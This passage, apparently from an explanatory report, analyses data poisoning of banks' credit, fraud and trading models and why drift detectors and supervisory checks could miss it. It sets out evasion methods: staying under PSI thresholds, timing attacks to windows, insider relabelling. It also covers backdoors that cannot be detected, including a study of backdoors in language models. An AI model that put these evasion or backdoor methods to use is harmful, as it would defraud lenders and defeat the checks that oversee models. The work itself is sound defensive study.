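| Covariate shift | $P'(X)\neq P(X)$ | A lender advertises to students, and more of them apply | A fraud ring sends in many applications with the same traits |
| Label shift | $P'(Y)\neq P(Y)$ | A boom halves the default rate | An employee marks bad loans as repaid throughout the loan book |
| Concept shift | $P'(Y\mid X)\neq P(Y\mid X)$ | A large employer opens in a district, and people there repay more reliably | A ring of borrowers repays small loans to make its profile look safe |

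Researchers often call the third type "real" drift, whatever caused it. A real shift in the sense of a change in the world can be of any type, and one event often produces all three. Suppose that 5% of borrowers default, and that 40% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers have heavy debts. Then

$$P(\text{default}\mid\text{heavy debts})=\frac{0.40\times0.05}{0.40\times0.05+0.10\times0.95}\approx17\%$$

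If a recession doubles the default rate and the 40% and 10% stay the same, this figure rises to 31%. The share of all borrowers with heavy debts also rises, from 11.5% to 13%.

Label flipping does not change *P(X)*, the distribution of borrowers' features. A lender that monitored only those features, for instance with the population stability index, would not detect it. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which deals with network attacks, makes the general point that a shift can make a model's decision rule wrong without changing the distribution of the observed data.

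### When no test can separate the two

The argument that nobody can tell poisoning from a real shift has four steps:

1. The lender has only its recorded data, *D*.
2. A test is a rule that looks at *D* and either raises an alarm or does not.
3. Some form of tampering, *T*, makes every possible dataset exactly as likely as some real shift, *R*, does.
4. Every test therefore raises an alarm equally often under *T* and under *R*.

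A test that caught 90% of such attacks would also raise a false alarm on 90% of the matching real shifts. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a better algorithm. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(T\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid T)}{P(D\mid R)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(R)}$$

Under step 3, the middle fraction equals 1, so a lender that thought a real shift was 100 times as likely as an attack before studying the data should think the same afterwards. This is the most defensible version of Hershkovitz's claim that financial poisoning resembles a change in the economy.

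The problem can be serious even when the match is imperfect. If the probability of every event under *T* is within 10 percentage points of its probability under *R*, a test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 10 points. For example, a test that wrongly flags 5% of real shifts would catch at most 15% of attacks.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes a case close to step 3. In a "data nullification" attack, the attackers know the training data well enough to mimic legitimate records perfectly. Retraining on the same features is then useless, so the defender has to collect new ones. A lender, for example, could confirm incomes with employers to get evidence from outside the file.

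Even when analysts can't tell from the data what caused a change, they can estimate how much of it could be false. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that contaminated data fit more than one value of a quantity such as an average, but that a researcher can often put bounds on it. Suppose a loan file shows an 8% default rate and attackers added at most 2% of its records. The true rate could be as low as 6.1%, if every added record was a default, or as high as 8.2%, if none was. If the lender's default rate was 5% the year before, it would know that some of the rise was real.

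However, the 2% limit has to come from a source other than the file, and such bounds can be too wide to help in a small group. In the earlier example of clean-label poisoning, a ring of borrowers supplied 80 of the 120 loans with one unusual combination of traits. An investigator who knew only that two thirds of those loans were suspect, and that 10% of the 120 had defaulted, could conclude only that the default rate among honest borrowers was between 0% and 30%.

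Step 3 is also much harder for some attackers than for others. In a book of 100,000 loans with a 5% default rate, customers who wanted to fake a rise to 10% would have to take out about 5,600 more loans and default on all of them. To fake a fall from 10% to 5%, they would have to take out and repay 100,000 more loans, doubling the size of the book. An employee who can edit outcomes would need to change only 5,000 of them to fake either shift. Convincingly faking an economic change across the whole loan book is therefore a realistic threat from insiders and intruders, but hardly from customers.

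### What attackers fail to match

In the small segment of the loan book where the ring borrowed, 30% of earlier borrowers had defaulted, but all 80 of the ring's loans were repaid. The chance of that happening with ordinary borrowers is less than one in a trillion, so the lender's own data would show that something had changed, but not whether the cause was a fraud ring or a new employer in the district.

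But a new employer would also affect people in other occupations and people who borrowed for other purposes, so the ring would have to imitate those effects too. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of difference in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, using simulated data in which they knew what caused what. When they changed one part of the system, the effects spread to everything that depended on it, and changes with different causes left different patterns.

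A recession usually raises defaults through lost jobs and lower incomes. If a lender saw defaults double while its customers' recorded incomes, debts and employment stayed the same, it would have reason to suspect the recorded defaults, but not proof, because a new bankruptcy law or a change in the lender's own definition of default could have the same effect. Barboza and colleagues, whose simulations did not include an attacker, add that when an important cause goes unrecorded, observational data alone can't show which relationships have stayed stable.

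Attacks also tend to change when the model changes. Sethi and Kantardzic note that drift caused by people evading a model affects only the malicious cases and depends on which model the defender has deployed. If suspicious applications cluster just inside a lender's cut-off and move when the lender moves it, a recession is unlikely to be the cause.

An attacker can reduce these traces, but doing so weakens the attack. Suppose the ring lets 16 of its 80 small loans default. A group of ordinary borrowers would do at least that well about 3% of the time, so a lender that checked 10,000 similar groups would find about 300 honest ones that looked as odd. This hides the ring well, but the recorded default rate for its combination of traits falls from 30% to only 23%, instead of 10%, and the retrained model may still refuse the large loans. This matters less to an attacker who can repeat the process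 over several rounds of retraining.

### Late and missing outcomes

The simplest way to find out whether a model has gone wrong is to compare its predictions with what happened. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports that checks on a model's performance are considered more reliable than checks on the distribution of its inputs. But performance checks require known outcomes, and a lender has to wait to see which loans default.

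Suppose the lender retrains its model in January, after the ring has repaid its small loans, and starts to approve the large ones. If the lender counts a loan as bad when the borrower falls 90 days behind within twelve months, it has to wait a year to know how many of the January loans are bad. It can spot a thief who never makes a payment within about four months, but one who keeps paying for most of the year can go unnoticed while the model approves more loans.

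Until the outcomes arrive, the lender can monitor only the model's inputs and scores. Sethi and Kantardzic found that detectors that rely on such data tend to raise too many alarms, because they react to any change in the data, including changes that don't reduce the model's accuracy. People have to spend time checking these alarms, and eventually they stop trusting the system.

Some outcomes, such as those of payments that an online platform blocks, are never observed. Similarly, a lender learns the default rate only for the applicants it approved, *P*(*Y* | *X*, approval), so only wrongful approvals will eventually produce evidence against a poisoned model.

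A score can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a poisoned model rates a creditworthy borrower as risky, the lender may charge 20% interest instead of 6%. On a five-year loan of €10,000, that raises the monthly payment from about €193 to €265. The borrower is then more likely to default, and a default would seem to confirm the score. An investigator who later compared predictions with outcomes would overestimate how well the model identifies risky borrowers.

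### The pandemic as a real shift

In 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic made some banks' models perform worse without any tampering. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) describes an August 2020 survey of 26 banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them, or about nine banks, reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models.

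*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) gives rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance as likely reasons. Forbearance lets borrowers pause or reduce their payments. A borrower who has lost their job but has an agreed pause has not missed a payment, so the lender's records may show the loan as sound. The training data would be much the same if an employee had marked troubled loans as sound. Government-guaranteed Bounce Back Loans also changed the mix of borrowers, because lenders made them without assessing applicants' creditworthiness.

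The survey shows that problems with models were common, but not how severe they were. Banks could describe an effect only as small or large, and the Bank of England says more research would be needed to tell how much the affected models mattered to each bank.

If a bank's model had been poisoned before that summer, the pandemic would have offered a convincing innocent explanation for its errors. The bank would not have stood out from its competitors either, since about a third of them reported damage to their models. According to Bholat and colleagues, the pandemic meant that banks had to recalibrate their models. This is a sensible response to a real shift, but if recent data are poisoned, fitting a model more closely to them makes the damage worse. However, banks also had evidence of the pandemic's effects outside their loan files. Official unemployment figures and the banks' own forbearance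 records could explain much of the change, and an error that they did not explain would have deserved a closer look.

### When the baseline moves

Detecting a change in data requires a baseline. Suppose a lender raises an alarm when the approval rate for any group moves by more than 2 percentage points from the previous quarter. An attacker who pushes one group's rate up by 1.5 points each quarter can raise it by 12 points in two years without setting off the alarm. If the lender instead compared each quarter with the rate before the attack began, the alarm would go off in the second quarter of the attack.

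A fixed baseline keeps triggering alarms after any lasting change in the economy, so the lender will sooner or later replace it with newer data. If those data are already poisoned, the attack becomes part of what the lender treats as normal.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows exactly which changes a detector misses when it compares two windows of data. If both windows have the same length and move forward in time, the detector misses any pattern that repeats over that length. With four-week windows, a ring that sent in its applications during the first week of every four would go undetected once the pattern was established, because every window would contain one such week. Simulations with 500 runs of each set-up matched the theory almost perfectly. Using several detectors with different windows leaves fewer patterns that can escape all of them.

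The length of the window also determines which changes count as ordinary. Hinder and colleagues looked for a leak in a water network using pressure readings. One-day windows flagged the weekends, when people use water differently, while one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. A lender faces a similar choice with paydays and holiday spending. Hinder and colleagues constructed their hidden shifts directly and did not poison a model, so their results show which shifts a detector can miss, but not how easily a borrower could exploit that weakness.

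### Detectors built for adversarial drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tried to build a detector that responds to real shifts and ignores fake ones. They say adversarial drift can make a system adapt to a change that never happened, or slow its adaptation to one that did. They distinguish attacks that inject isolated bad records from attacks whose bad records form a coherent pattern. The second type is harder to catch because the records support one another and do not look like outliers.

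Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data. When its reconstructions of new data get steadily worse, the data have probably changed. To resist poisoning, it limits the influence of extreme records on its training and switches off inputs that look corrupted. They compared it with five existing detectors on twelve data streams, none of them financial. Half were artificial and half came from fields such as particle physics and network security. They attacked each stream either by flipping the labels of 5% to 25% of records or by inserting between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 records each.

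Each of the six detectors triggered updates to the same kind of classifier. Under heavy label flipping, classifiers using the five older detectors often performed close to random guessing, and with enough false patterns they performed worse than random guessing. With the new detector, accuracy did not fall sharply on any stream, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Korycki and Krawczyk also report a robustness score, but they define it as a loss and then treat higher values as better, so the accuracy results are easier to rely on.

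The detector depends on an extra assumption, so its success does not refute the identification argument. Korycki and Krawczyk expect a real shift to become increasingly common in the data, while an attack comes and goes and makes up a small share of the records. That may be reasonable for a whole stream. In the ring's part of the loan book, though, poisoned loans outnumber honest ones two to one, and a real change that affected only a few borrowers could look like an attack. The experiments also measured how accurate the classifiers remained, not how often the detector correctly told an attack from a real shift.

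Korycki and Krawczyk repeated the tests with labels for only 5% to 30% of records, and their detector still did best. This is encouraging for firms that can't check every case. It is less relevant to lending, where the labels don't exist yet.

Unlike those attackers, the ones tested by Yang, Lie and Papernot (August 2026) in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* try to fool the detector itself. The study is about malware, not finance. The defender has one model that classifies files as harmless or malicious and a second that picks out the files least like its training data, usually 500 of them, for a human analyst. To get a malicious file through, the attacker has to have it classified as harmless and keep it off the analyst's list.

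The attackers knew a tenth of the training data and could not choose labels. They used a clean-label backdoor, adding a trigger to harmless files and getting those files into the retraining data. This worked very well against the classifier alone. In one set of tests with 100 poisoned files, 87% to 100% of malicious files with the trigger passed as harmless, and adding more poisoned files either maintained or raised that rate.

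Against the two models together, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. Some of the drift detectors compress each file into a short code and then try to rebuild the file from it. To rebuild many similar poisoned files accurately, such a detector has to give them different codes. Because there is limited room near the centre of the harmless group, it learns to place files with the trigger further out, where they look unusual. When the attackers left the training data alone, larger changes to the malicious files could similarly make the attack less successful.

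These results support the view that more aggressive attacks leave clearer traces, at least with this kind of detector. But the attacks still often worked, and for simplicity Yang and colleagues poisoned every file added at retraining, which would be unusual in practice. A malware analyst can also take a suspicious file apart to find out what it does, whereas a loan officer can check the documents in an unusual application but can't find out that day whether the applicant will repay.

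### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Other researchers have studied whether someone could hide tampering in a finished model even from an expert who examines it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The bank tests the model on data it has kept back, and the model does well. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it sells customers a service that tells them how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model always approves them.

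Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can do noticeably better than chance at telling the altered model from an honestly trained one. This condition is weaker than step 3 of the identification argument, because the two kinds of model do differ and a computer with unlimited time could find the difference. The researchers prove that no feasible computation can find it, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

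The first of two main constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a hidden component that checks the small details of each application for a valid signature and changes the decision if there is one. If the signature scheme is secure, a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers will never find an application on which the original and altered models disagree. This guarantee does not extend to a bank that can read the model's code.

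The second construction extends that far only for particular kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, a method that passes the inputs through many randomly chosen functions and fits a simple model to the results. The company uses the right data and the right algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. If a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve, even an auditor with the whole model and its training data can't detect this. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, assuming it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network. Neither proof covers random forests, which several of the fraud experiments used.

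Both constructions require a malicious trainer. A borrower who repays loans strategically, or a vendor who supplies a bad data feed, does not control the random numbers or the code. Goldwasser and colleagues write, without proving it, that strategies based on data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable", because statistical methods for finding poisoned records already exist. The two constructions should worry a bank that buys finished models from a company it has little reason to trust, but they do not show that poisoned data are undetectable.

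*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker working through labels alone cannot install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn. The attacker installs the backdoor by giving the training algorithm examples that teach it the rule. A defender who has the model's weights and an equal number of correctly labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

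Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 trigger examples. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was hard to learn, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

The proof does not cover attacks in which the attacker also tailors the features of the poisoned records to the secret rule, as a clean-label attacker might. It is also about working out a trigger rule from known examples, not about detecting a backdoor. A lender would probably get those examples from approved loans that had gone bad. It would have to wait for the loans to fail, then separate those approved because of the backdoor from those that had failed for ordinary reasons.

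## Why can a poisoned model pass a bank supervisor's checks?

A supervisor usually learns about a bank's model from documents the bank produces. In the United States, examiners from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can ask how the bank built a model, who validated it and how it has performed since. The answers mostly show how closely the model's predictions match the bank's records. If someone has altered those records, a poisoned model can match them as closely as a sound model would match accurate ones, and the bank's staff can report the match in good faith.

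Hershkovitz does not specify the regulatory signals, but US guidance describes the main checks that could produce them. Simple arithmetic shows how an attack would affect the results of some common ones.

### What the US guidance asks of banks

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk with a new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and the handbook booklet on model risk, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

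SR 26-2 describes three parts of validation. A bank reviews the model's design, including the choice of data, compares the model's outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and monitors whether the model still performs as expected. The people doing this work should have enough expertise and independence to challenge the developers, and enough influence to get changes made. Internal audit generally checks that they did the work properly rather than repeating it.

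A careful validator could find poisoned data at any of these stages, especially since the agencies list a critical assessment of data quality among the possible tests. But the guidance never mentions poisoning or tampering. The agencies say a model may need monitoring because of changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions", so a validator working through that list would be looking for real shifts.

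The OCC knows about the risk. It discussed the threats and benefits of AI for banks in its Semiannual Risk Perspective, released on 7 May according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). The law firm Goodwin's note *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as listing "data poisoning issues" among the governance challenges of more advanced AI. The OCC report came three weeks after the agencies published guidance that did not use the term "data poisoning".

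The agencies recommend that banks understand the development data behind vendor models and data, and keep comparing the results with outcomes. A vendor may keep its data and code secret, so the bank may be able to do only the comparison. SR 26-2 also recommends assessing the combined risk of models that rely on the same data. This matters for poisoning because banks often validate one model by benchmarking it against another. If both learned from the same corrupted feed, their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

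### A loan book with 400 false labels

Suppose a lender trains its credit model on 100,000 old loans, of which 4,000 defaulted. One segment, say self-employed builders in one region, has 2,000 of the loans and 500 of the defaults. An employee changes 400 of those 500 labels from "defaulted" to "repaid". The segment's recorded default rate falls from 25% to 5%, but the rate across all the loans falls only from 4.0% to 3.6%. The figures are invented, and the example assumes the retrained model learns the segment's recorded rate exactly.

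Many lenders watch for changes with the population stability index (PSI). They divide a baseline population into bands, for example by income or by credit score, and compare the share of people in each band then and now:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share in band *i* at the baseline and $a_i$ is the share now. Lenders customarily treat a PSI below 0.10 as stable, 0.10 to 0.25 as a moderate shift, and above 0.25 as a large shift. SR 26-2 does not prescribe the index or any thresholds.

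The employee changed no incomes, debts or other features, so the PSI of every input is exactly 0. The scores do change. Suppose the lender had sorted its borrowers into five score bands, each with 20% of the book, and the builders were all in the riskiest. The retrained model moves them to the next band. The riskiest band then has 18% of the book and its neighbour has 22%:

$$\text{PSI}=(0.18-0.20)\ln\frac{0.18}{0.20}+(0.22-0.20)\ln\frac{0.22}{0.20}\approx0.004$$

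A PSI of 0.004 is one twenty-fifth of the lower threshold of 0.10. The employee could move almost 10% of the whole book from one band to the other before the PSI reached that threshold. The index also ignores the order of the bands, so it would still be 0.004 if the model moved the builders straight to the safest band.

The customary thresholds are part of the reason. If the lender compared 5,000 new applicants with the 100,000 old borrowers and nothing had changed, random variation would produce an average PSI of about 0.0008, and a value above 0.002 only about 5% of the time. A PSI of 0.004 would therefore be unusual. But the mix of applicants constantly changes a little for innocent reasons, such as the season or an advertising campaign, and a lender that investigated every value above 0.002 would probably spend much of its time on these changes.

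Comparing the old and new models' scores segment by segment would be more useful, because the lender would see the builders' scores all change at once. But a retrained model is supposed to change some scores, and the altered records would appear to justify this change. If the lender had kept an earlier copy of the loan file, the lender could see that the builders' history had been different.

Testing the model on loans held back from training would not reveal the problem either. If the lender held back a random 30% of its loans, the test set would include about 600 of the builders' loans. About 150 of these would have defaulted, but the records would show only about 30, which is also what the model would predict. SR 26-2 also mentions out-of-time testing, in which a bank tests the model on a different period from the training data. This would help only if the employee had not altered the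 labels for that period.

### Checking the files

Examiners can also check individual loan files. If an examiner drew 100 of the 100,000 loans at random and compared each label with the payment history, the chance of finding at least one of the 400 false labels would be 33%. With 500 loans, it would be 87%. But a single wrong label among several hundred loans would look like a clerical error, which is much more common than sabotage.

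The result also depends on how the examiner picks the files. An examiner worried about credit risk has good reason to concentrate on loans that went bad. If the examiner selects those loans by their recorded label, the sample will include none of the 400, because the records show them as repaid.

### What back-testing would show

Suppose the lender now makes 50,000 new loans, 1,000 of them to builders in that region. The model predicts that 50 of the builders will default, and 250 do. Even 100 such loans would expose the error, with 25 defaults against a prediction of 5. A gap that large is so unlikely to occur by chance that it would stand out among 10,000 segments of the same size.

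But the lender has to wait about a year for these outcomes, and it keeps lending with the poisoned model in the meantime.

The check also has to cover individual segments, because a gap in the overall default rate can have an innocent explanation. Across all 50,000 new loans, the model predicts 1,800 defaults (3.6%) and 2,000 occur (4.0%). Chance rarely produces a gap that large in so many loans, but a risk committee could reasonably attribute it to a slightly weaker economy, since default rates can move by more than 0.4 percentage points from one year to the next.

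The back-test would not detect the manipulation if the employee kept altering four out of every five defaults. The records would then show 50 defaults among the 1,000 new loans, as the model predicted. The lender's accounts would still show the missing money, but a validator who took the outcomes from the loan file would not see it.

### How recalibration can entrench the damage

Under SR 26-2, the responses to poor performance are adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment. Recalibration usually means correcting the level of a model's predictions without changing how it ranks borrowers. If the lender in the example forecast defaults of 3.6% and saw 4.0%, it could recalibrate by multiplying every prediction by 4.0/3.6.

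| Borrowers | Real default rate | Poisoned model's forecast | Forecast after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders in the region (2% of the book) | 25% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Everyone else (98%) | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Whole book | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.0% |

The forecast for the whole book is now right, so the only visible sign of trouble has disappeared. The forecast for the builders is still less than a quarter of the real rate. The forecast for everyone else was right before the recalibration and is now too high, so some of these borrowers may pay more or be rejected. This happens even though the new outcome data is genuine, because the recalibration spreads the error in the builders' forecast over the whole book.

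Refitting the model on all the data would do better, but not much at first. The builders' old loans have 100 recorded defaults out of 2,000, and the new ones have 250 out of 1,000, for a combined rate of 11.7%. After two more years, each adding 1,000 accurately recorded outcomes with the same default rate as the new loans, the combined rate would be 17%, still well below the real 25%.

If the lender instead discarded the old loans and trained only on the new ones, it would get the right answer at once. Redevelopment can therefore repair a poisoned model even if nobody realises there was an attack. But when the corruption is in the new data, as with the ring of borrowers, the old records are the accurate ones, and a lender that gave more weight to recent loans would help the attacker. To choose the right period, the lender would have to know roughly when the corruption began.

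SR 26-2 also mentions overlays, which are corrections a bank applies to a model's output. If the lender found the losses on the builders' loans but not the cause, it could add 20 percentage points to the builders' predicted default rate or send their applications to a loan officer. That would limit the losses while it investigated.

### The back-test for trading losses

In trading, the outcome is usually known by the next day, so a poisoned model should be easier to catch. Banks that use their own models to set capital for trading losses have long reported value at risk (VaR). A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only 1% of trading days.

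The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, designed a simple test of this figure. The bank counts the days in the last 250 on which its loss exceeded VaR. Up to four such exceptions put the model in the green zone, where the test adds nothing to the bank's capital requirement. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the requirement rises with the number of exceptions. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where supervisors presume that something is wrong with the model.

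A correct model has an 89% chance of being in the green zone. Now suppose that tampering has made the model's VaR too low, so that it covers only 98% of days. The expected number of exceptions doubles from 2.5 to 5, and if the days are independent, the chance of staying green is

$$P(X\le4)=\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{250-k}\approx0.44$$

The model would land in the yellow zone about 53% of the time and the red zone about 3% of the time. Checking over several years makes the error easier to catch, because the chance of a green result in each of three consecutive years is only about 8%. Such a small error also does limited damage. If the bank's daily gains and losses followed a bell curve, a VaR that covered 98% of days instead of 99% would be about 12% too low.

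More seriously, the test counts exceptions but ignores their size. A loss of ten times VaR adds one to the count, the same as a loss slightly above VaR. If an attacker made a model overlook one rare but enormous risk, the bank might therefore have no exceptions for years and then a single one that ruined it.

When exceptions occur, the bank has to explain them. In its 1996 framework for the test, the Basel Committee suggested four kinds of explanation: a basic failure in the model or its data, a model that is not precise enough, bad luck or unexpected market movements, and trading during the day that changed the bank's positions. The list does not include deliberate tampering, though a diligent investigation of a basic failure in the model or its data might uncover it.

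Poisoning a VaR model would also be difficult, because many of these models use fairly simple statistics of past market prices, which outsiders struggle to corrupt. The trading profits and losses used to check the model are hard to fake too, because they have to agree with the bank's accounts. A lender's records of which borrowers defaulted may not have a similar daily check.

### Banks and models that the guidance leaves out

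SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the guidance generally does not apply to models at smaller banks unless those banks have significant exposure to model risk. The agencies otherwise expect smaller banks to rely on internal controls suited to their size. A small lender that buys its credit model from a vendor may therefore have the least access to the training data and the least guidance on checking the model.

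State agencies may fill some of this gap. They supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting a bank's AI.

Even large banks don't have to follow SR 26-2. The agencies write that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They can still act against violations of the law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" resulting from poor model risk management. In the loan example, an examiner could not object just because the lender never back-tested by segment. The examiner would have to show that the omission was unsafe or unsound, and 400 false labels in a large bank's files might not seem serious enough.

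Regulators are changing what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists a final rule of 27 August on such practices and on "matters requiring attention", the notices that examiners use to demand a correction. The version that the OCC and the FDIC proposed in October 2025 tied both mainly to material financial harm. In autumn 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, as Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports. A threshold based on material harm suits problems whose harm examiners can already see, but poisoning may do little harm until the attacker decides to use it.

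### Generative AI and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies called these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a conventional credit-scoring or fraud model, even if it uses machine learning, but not a language model that reads financial news for a trading desk, despite the risk of poisoned documents in its training text.

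In April the agencies said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Regulators use such requests to gather evidence from banks and the public before writing new rules or guidance. As of 2 December 2026, the OCC's list of bulletins did not include one. It did include a September proposal for new guidance on the risks of outside suppliers, whose comment period the agency extended in November.

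On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for its own staff to use when examining banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it adopted for artificial intelligence after an executive order (OCC, 2026). The framework leaves conventional models under the April guidance, so it mainly covers generative and agentic systems.

Parts of the OCC's framework would help against poisoning. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it covers the quality and provenance of data, and includes the integrity of data and models under cybersecurity. Examiners may also consider whether a bank monitors both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. In the loan example, this would mean checking the builders separately as well as the whole loan book. But the framework sets no requirements for banks,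 and it applies least to conventional credit models, where a lender would most need such a check.

Supervisors' current questions also focus on risks other than poisoned training data. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have been asking banks about advanced AI. The questions include whether the banks use Chinese technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The sources were anonymous and did not give a complete list of questions, so some examiners may also be asking about training data.

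### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK approach is similar to the US one but somewhat firmer. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its principles for model risk management in 2023, and they took effect on 17 May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles cover how a bank identifies, governs, develops and independently validates its models, and how it limits the harm when they fail. A named senior manager is responsible for the whole framework.

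The UK definition of a model is broad and has no general exclusion for generative AI. The principles are expectations rather than detailed rules, but supervisors can consider a bank's failure to meet them. As in the United States, the evidence would come largely from the bank's own validation work. A validator in London who tested the poisoned credit model on 30,000 loans from the altered file would get the same reassuring result as one in New York.

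Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the technical safeguards of high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which is the manipulation of training data, and tampering with pre-trained components. If a system keeps learning in service, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A bank that develops such a system for its own use counts as the provider and must comply.

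Breaching these legal duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Banks' existing supervisors will generally enforce the Act. However, "where appropriate" leaves a lot to judgement, and Article 15 sets no test for telling poisoned data from a real shift. A bank could adopt sensible security measures and still miss the 400 labels, particularly if the person who changed them had permission to edit the file.

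The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Paladini and colleagues simulated a thief who poisoned banks' fraud-detection models with ordinary-looking transfers. Because of the exclusion, the clause on data poisoning would not cover those models even after December 2027.

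## Would market surveillance or incident reporting catch it?

Beyond a bank's own validation, exchanges and market regulators monitor trading for signs of manipulation, and banks must report serious computer incidents to their supervisors. Surveillance can catch someone who trades to mislead a model, but it would miss an employee who edits a loan file, because that involves no trading. Incident reporting also covers tampering with loan files, but only if the bank realises an incident has occurred.

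### What trade surveillance looks for

Exchanges record the time, price and size of every order, along with a code for the firm or account behind it. Surveillance software searches these records for patterns that match known forms of manipulation, such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them. The software typically flags spoofing when a trader places a large order on one side of the market, completes a smaller trade on the other side, and cancels the large order soon afterwards. Other alerts flag traders who buy from themselves or who trade heavily just before an exchange sets its closing price. Because manipulators may use several accounts, the software is also designed to link accounts that share an owner or repeatedly act together.

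Analysts then review the alerts, most of which are false because honest traders constantly cancel orders. Suppose a system checks a million episodes of placing and cancelling orders in a day, 20 of them manipulative. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the analysts get 18 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Tuning the system to detect smaller distortions would add false alerts.

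Each exchange sees only its own orders, so regulators need to combine records from several. In the United States, a shared audit trail covers orders for shares and options, but not futures. In the European Union, brokers and trading venues must report suspicious orders to national regulators. Even with good records, finding a manipulator can take a long time. US regulators published a detailed reconstruction of the May 2010 Flash Crash in less than five months, but prosecutors took almost five years to charge the trader whose fake orders they linked to the crash.

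A spoofer trying to corrupt a rival's model sets off the same alerts as any other spoofer, so surveillance gives some protection against poisoning through market prices.

Most of the attacks described so far involve no trading on an exchange. A market regulator would not see the employee who relabels defaulted loans, the vendor who delivers a corrupted file or the thief who transfers money from customers' accounts.

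A poisoned trading model is a partial exception, because the attacker may have to trade to profit from it. Suppose a contractor plants a backdoor that makes a fund's model overpay for a stock, then sells the stock to the fund. Both sides' orders are genuine, so a spoofing alert would not go off. An analyst who searched for accounts that repeatedly made money from one fund might still find the contractor. But if the backdoor made the model place and cancel orders, the alert would flag the fund, which is the victim.

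### A crash that the models predict

*The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a hostile state or a large company could use trades to move the prices of some stocks slightly, so that forecasting models predict a steep fall in the market. Investors who follow the models would sell, and their selling would cause the fall.

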